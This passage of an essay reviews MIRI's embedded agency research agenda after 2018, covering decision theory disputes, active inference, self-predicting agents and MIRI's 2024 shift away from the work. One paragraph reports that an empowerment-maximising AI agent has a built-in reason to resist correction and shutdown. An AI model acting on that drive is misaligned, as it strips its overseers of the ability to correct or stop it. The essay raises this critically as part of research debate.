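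In their comparison with people, someone who is going to take the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." The prediction is absurd but harmless, because the person still takes the $10. The five-and-ten agent acts on an equally absurd belief about the $10 and takes the $5. Vagueness about heaps causes people little trouble, but here a designer has to fill in the vague part somehow, and one way of doing so loses five dollars.

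The doubt is a reason not to expect a single correct definition. Demski later gave up that expectation when he proposed specifying only which beliefs about possible actions are coherent. But he kept looking for rules that an agent could follow, and nothing suggests that Wittgenstein persuaded him. To justify dropping the question altogether, the doubters would have to show that a program can choose well without an answer to it.

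### Embodiment in formal terms

By October 2025, supporters of embodiment had put part of their case in machine learning terms. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) takes two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that the agent is part of its environment, so events can alter its sensors, motors and the policy it uses to choose actions. The second is that the agent is mortal, meaning that unless it works to avoid them, it drifts towards states from which it can never act again.

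An agent in this position has a reason to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this with "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight squares on a grid within its time limit has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If it gets stuck in a corridor where it can reach only two squares, it has 1 bit. A dead agent can bring about only one state, so it has 0 bits.

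They argue that this drive can lead to care for others. Other agents can expand or limit an agent's future options, so a far-sighted agent benefits from keeping its partners healthy and able to act. Since the line between self and world isn't fixed, the agent may also come to treat reliable partners as an extension of itself.

The experiments they cite give this only limited support. In one, two agents each had to keep their own bodies in balance to survive. They helped each other only when the designers made the partner's distress part of each agent's own drive; being able to see the partner's condition was not enough. In another, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more, but its designers had included the pet's states among those whose variety it was maximising. Neither agent came to care because it was vulnerable, since the designers had to connect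 its motivation to the other creature.

The framework fixes one fault of AIXI, its inability to represent damage to its own processor. A designer can make an agent's eyesight depend on its energy supply, or let damage change its policy, and then see whether it learns to look after itself. This is a more realistic setting for the embedded agent's problems, but it doesn't solve them. The designer still decides which parts of the simulation are the agent and which events affect them. The framework also doesn't help an agent reason about an action it won't take, assign a probability to an unproved theorem, or trust a successor whose reasoning it can't follow.

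The proposal may make corrigibility harder to achieve. MIRI already expected most agents to have some reason to resist correction. An agent that maximises empowerment has that reason built into its objective, because being switched off permanently leaves it with no options. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share our priorities. The second claim is most plausible while the agent depends on people to keep it running, and much less plausible for a successor that can run without them.

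## What moved the agenda after 2018

If reading older work changes research, the change should be easiest to see where someone who knows that work joins the project. There are three good cases to check. A philosopher wrote a paper with MIRI's director, an alignment researcher took up a theory from neuroscience, and a team mostly at Google combined AIXI with ideas from philosophy and game theory.

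### A philosopher's paper with MIRI

Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher who works on rational belief and choice, presented "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Nate Soares at a 2017 workshop. The Journal of Philosophy published it in 2020. Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by finding cases that its rivals get wrong.

One case is the philosopher Arif Ahmed's variation on Death in Damascus, in which Death perfectly predicts the traveller's choice of city. The traveller values survival at $1,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Buying the coin gives a 50% chance of survival, so it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Without it, the traveller is certain to die. But a causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever probability they assign to Death being in each city, at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance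 of survival for free. That is worth at least $500, so the causal decision theorist doesn't buy the coin and dies.

Levinstein and Soares's own case adds a third destination, Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. The traveller's payoffs in dollars are:

| Traveller goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
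|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is the worst choice in every column of the payoff table, so a causal decision theorist goes to one of the cities and gets 0. A functional decision theorist expects to meet Death wherever they go, so they choose Olympus, which then yields 500 while either city yields 0. An evidential decision theorist also chooses Olympus, but Levinstein and Soares reject evidential decision theory because it recommends paying the blackmailer in a version of Evidential Blackmail about termites.

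Levinstein and Soares leave two questions to future work because the right answers seem clear in their examples. One is how to handle logical counterfactuals, the agenda's open problem, and the other is when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one. They restate the open problem for philosophers and add good evidence against causal decision theory, but they don't solve the problem.

Levinstein may have changed direction more than MIRI did. The University of Illinois' undated staff profile, *Ben Levinstein*, says that he is a proponent of functional decision theory "on some days" and that his interests have begun to shift towards AI alignment.

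### Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections

Other philosophers took part as critics. Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned two close predecessors, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. He also thought their theory, functional decision theory, gave terrible advice. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows he will never be blackmailed again. The theory recommends refusing because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz replied that this man already has been.

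In another of his examples, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but suspects that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the right choice under that theory were not to have children, they probably wouldn't exist. They would rather exist miserably than not exist, so under the theory they should have children. Causal decision theorists in the same position don't have children and have much better lives.

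Schwarz suggested that agents could also be made to resist blackmail by changing what they care about. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and an agent that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. He credited the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn with explaining this idea well. The suggestion could have given MIRI a different problem to work on, but it has a drawback for anyone building a successor, which would then want something its designer doesn't. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thought such situations practically never arise, a claim that is more convincing about people than about programs whose code others can read and copy.

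William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) grew out of a colleague's suggestion of a quick attempt to understand why academic decision theorists and MIRI's circle disagreed. It describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, so an agent who follows it burns to death. MacAskill thinks that people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

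He also argued that most predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. Functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes in that case, although the appeal of taking one was a main reason for proposing the theory. Demski suggested in a comment on a draft that the theory's supporters could accept this result.

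Demski's main reply to MacAskill, posted below the critique, was that "functional decision theory" was an umbrella term and partly vague by design. He preferred to defend updateless decision theory, which has a clear standard: choose the policy with the highest expected value before any evidence arrives. By this standard, the bomb case comes down to a comparison of two policies:

- An agent that always takes the right box loses $100 every time.
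- An agent that takes the left box, even when it sees a bomb, nearly always finds the box empty and pays nothing. It dies once in 10²⁴ cases.

The second policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski added that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it, and should judge those agents across everything that could have happened.

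This doesn't answer MacAskill, who agrees that some policies are good to have but denies that this makes each resulting act rational. It does separate two problems that Yudkowsky and Soares had presented together. According to Demski, updateless decision theory can handle a single agent in a fully specified game without any account of logical counterfactuals. Such an account becomes necessary when agents can prove things about themselves, and he thought evidential decision theory then faced much the same difficulty.

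In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* described the debate as deadlocked, with neither side willing to give up its intuitions. The philosophers' objections led MIRI's researchers to state their standard more clearly, but there is no sign that anyone at MIRI dropped or replaced a problem because of them.

### Active inference

Jan Kulveit leads a research group that studies systems made up of people and AIs. In December 2023, he and his coauthors published a paper that compares language models with the agents described by active inference, a neuroscience theory that Karl Friston and others developed. He explained the comparison to Filan in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*.

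The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and passes on only the errors. Active inference extends this to action. If I predict that I will soon be holding a cup of tea but my hand is empty, I can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. Supporters of the theory think the same equations describe both. To act, the brain assumes that the cup is in the hand and works out where the muscles would most likely be.

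A creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors would look for a predictable environment, so the theory has to represent goals too, and it does so with predictions that never change, such as that body temperature will be normal. If the body cools, the creature can't revise this prediction and has to find warmth. Filan was not sure that this removes the difference between believing and wanting. Someone who predicts that they will see a cup could make the prediction true by looking at a picture of one.

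Kulveit thought that much of what alignment researchers had written about language models as predictors or "simulators" repeated active inference under new names. His own contribution was to point out that, unlike the agents active inference describes, a language model does nothing during its main training that changes the text it receives next. Once people use it, its outputs affect the world, but it learns from those effects slowly or not at all. He and his coauthors asked what would happen if models learned from their effects faster.

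Kulveit's question about language models is a good one, but it wasn't on MIRI's list, so he mostly replaced the agenda's problems rather than solving them. His complaint about reinvention is also about newer writing on language models, not Demski and Garrabrant's work.

In active inference, an agent performs an action by predicting it, which is an unusual view of how an agent knows its own choices. But this way of choosing would apparently fail in Evidential Blackmail. After the demand arrives, an agent that assumes there is no scandal will infer that it is about to pay, and so it pays. Kulveit compared the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists had several formulations and didn't yet know which were equivalent. He suspected that some versions were meant to explain too much. A MIRI researcher who turned to active inference in 2014 would have found a promising research programme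 but no finished mathematics to borrow.

### Agents that predict themselves

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, including AIXI's inventor Marcus Hutter, published the closest thing yet to a version of AIXI for an agent like Emmy. AIXI considers programs that produce only its observations and rewards, while the new agents consider programs for whole universes, which also produce the agent's actions. Each agent predicts its own actions, observes them, and learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

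An agent's own choices can therefore be evidence about others. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 to a lone defector. Suppose an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice with probability q:

- Cooperating is worth 2q.
- Defecting is worth 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating is better if q is above 75%. An ordinary game theorist would say that the other player's choice doesn't depend on this player's, in which case defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

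The agent doesn't need to be told that the other player is similar, because it starts by giving simpler universes more weight, as AIXI does. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes only 1,000 plus a short instruction to use the description twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of starting belief always expects some connection between its own behaviour and its environment.

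All this works only if the true universe is among those the agent considers, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Suppose the agent initially gives the true universe a weight of 1/1,024. It then gives any course of events at least 1/1,024 of its true probability. Bad predictions lower this ratio, and since it can't fall below 1/1,024, the agent can't go on predicting badly forever. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 result on players who learn to predict one another relies on the grain of truth condition.

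The condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind. As Demski and Garrabrant pointed out, AIXI can't appear in any world it considers, so two AIXI agents can't include each other in their hypotheses. Adding hypotheses doesn't help by itself, because an agent that reasons about a longer list is more complicated, and the longer list may still leave it out.

Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. Given a program and a probability p, one of these imaginary devices answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may use the oracle too, which seems to invite a paradox:

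1. A program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50%, and then does the opposite.
2. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again.
3. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time.
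4. The true probability is then exactly 50%, so the random answer is allowed.

An agent can use such an oracle to find which of its actions has the higher expected value. A program with an oracle can therefore compute the best choice, so agents that choose this way can appear in each other's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to universes that include the agent itself, and prove that their agents have a grain of truth.

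This answers Demski and Garrabrant's objection, but only for an ideal agent. Nobody can build the oracle, and an agent that had one would be unlike Emmy, who can't hold even one complete hypothesis about her world.

The framework is less successful with actions that the agent doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. A grain of truth makes those beliefs accurate about what actually happens, but not necessarily about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent might always take the $5 because it believes that taking the $10 would bring nothing. All its predictions come true, and its choice is the best one according to its beliefs. The definition doesn't seem to rule this out. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stronger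 equilibrium, in which agents respond to the actual similarities between them, but their guarantee covers only the subjective one.

They also adopt evidential decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares had rejected as fatally flawed. An agent that follows this theory still pays the blackmailer, even when it is modeled as part of its universe.

Even so, this is the best case for reading widely. Meulemans and colleagues base their equilibria on work by Kalai and Lehrer and on a 2003 paper by Wolfgang Spohn. In game theory's usual equilibrium, players choose independently. Spohn allowed their choices to be correlated and asked whether each player's act was best given what it implied about the others. On this approach, two players can rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. MIRI's researchers knew some of Spohn's later work and cited Kalai and Lehrer. But the reflective oracle came from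 MIRI's own circle, and reading philosophy or economics would not have supplied it.

### Changes from inside MIRI

MIRI's own researchers also changed the agenda. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* names two frameworks as the institute's most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames directly address where to place the agent, and treat the division between agent and environment as one of several ways to carve up a situation rather than as a given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism tries to do without the grain-of-truth assumption that a reasoner's hypotheses include the true one.

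The same update lists an essay called "Radical Probabilism" among Demski's highlights of the year. Demski thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective, even though one could see it as merely explaining logical induction. The phrase comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who used it for the view that people can revise their beliefs rationally without ever becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's idea did affect how Demski, who co-wrote the agenda, saw his subject. But logical induction was already four years old, so the idea helped him interpret the result rather than find it.

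### Why MIRI cut back the work

Soares wrote in the 2020 update that a mostly unpublished research project, which MIRI had begun in 2017, had "largely failed". This project was separate from embedded agency, on which work continued on a smaller scale. The 2017 project aimed to find a practical basis for building AI that could be aligned, without relying on the methods used to train neural networks. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. MIRI gave it up partly because progress was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

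MIRI ended this work in 2024, when it announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. MIRI called the team's work "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

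Language models were a major reason for this. MIRI (2024) reported in a January strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI therefore made policy and communications its main priorities, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that the Agent Foundations work could help produce theory for safety standards.

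MIRI had money throughout this period. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, far more than the grant that followed the 2016 reviews. MIRI gave the same reason for the change in the update as in its earlier announcements, which was that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

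Unfamiliarity with older literature doesn't come up in any of these statements. This is only weak evidence that it didn't matter, since the statements are about a change of strategy, not about why particular problems remained unsolved. One reader commenting on the 2024 announcement asked for a postmortem on the Agent Foundations work, which would have been the place to discuss it. People also complain of slow progress when they have to work out known results for themselves. But earlier reading could plausibly have prevented delays of a few years at most, as with tiling and logical induction, and MIRI thought the whole field was much further behind than that.

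### Who carried on

The researchers who left had more trouble with money than MIRI did. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't yet found funding. Much of his research time that year had gone to the discussions that led to the team's departure and then to looking for jobs and grants. Losing a few months this way set research back as much as failing to find an old theorem.

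Infra-Bayesianism continued outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported new work on it and hoped for support from ARIA, a British government research funder. Demski later worked on tiling with coauthors. Hutter, who had no part in writing the agenda, helped produce two of the most substantial papers on embedded agency in 2025. A MIRI employee, commenting on the organization's fundraising post (MIRI, 2025), gave the personal opinion that the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Google's interest somewhat supports the claim about the team's ideas.

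Because of language models, MIRI's leaders came to believe there was too little time for the agenda, while other people gained a reason to take it up. Kulveit wanted to know what kind of agent a language model is. Meulemans and colleagues point out that models trained to predict text already predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent that models itself is no longer just a thought experiment.

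As of December 2026, no AI system appears to have solved a problem on the 2018 list, although AI systems have become very good at proving theorems. One likely reason is that most of the problems require finding the right definition, and a proof can't begin until someone has proposed one. Some of the remaining questions are precise enough to try, such as when agents that predict themselves reach the stronger of Meulemans and colleagues' two equilibria. An AI system might settle that question even if no one agrees on what it means for the five-and-ten agent to take the ten.
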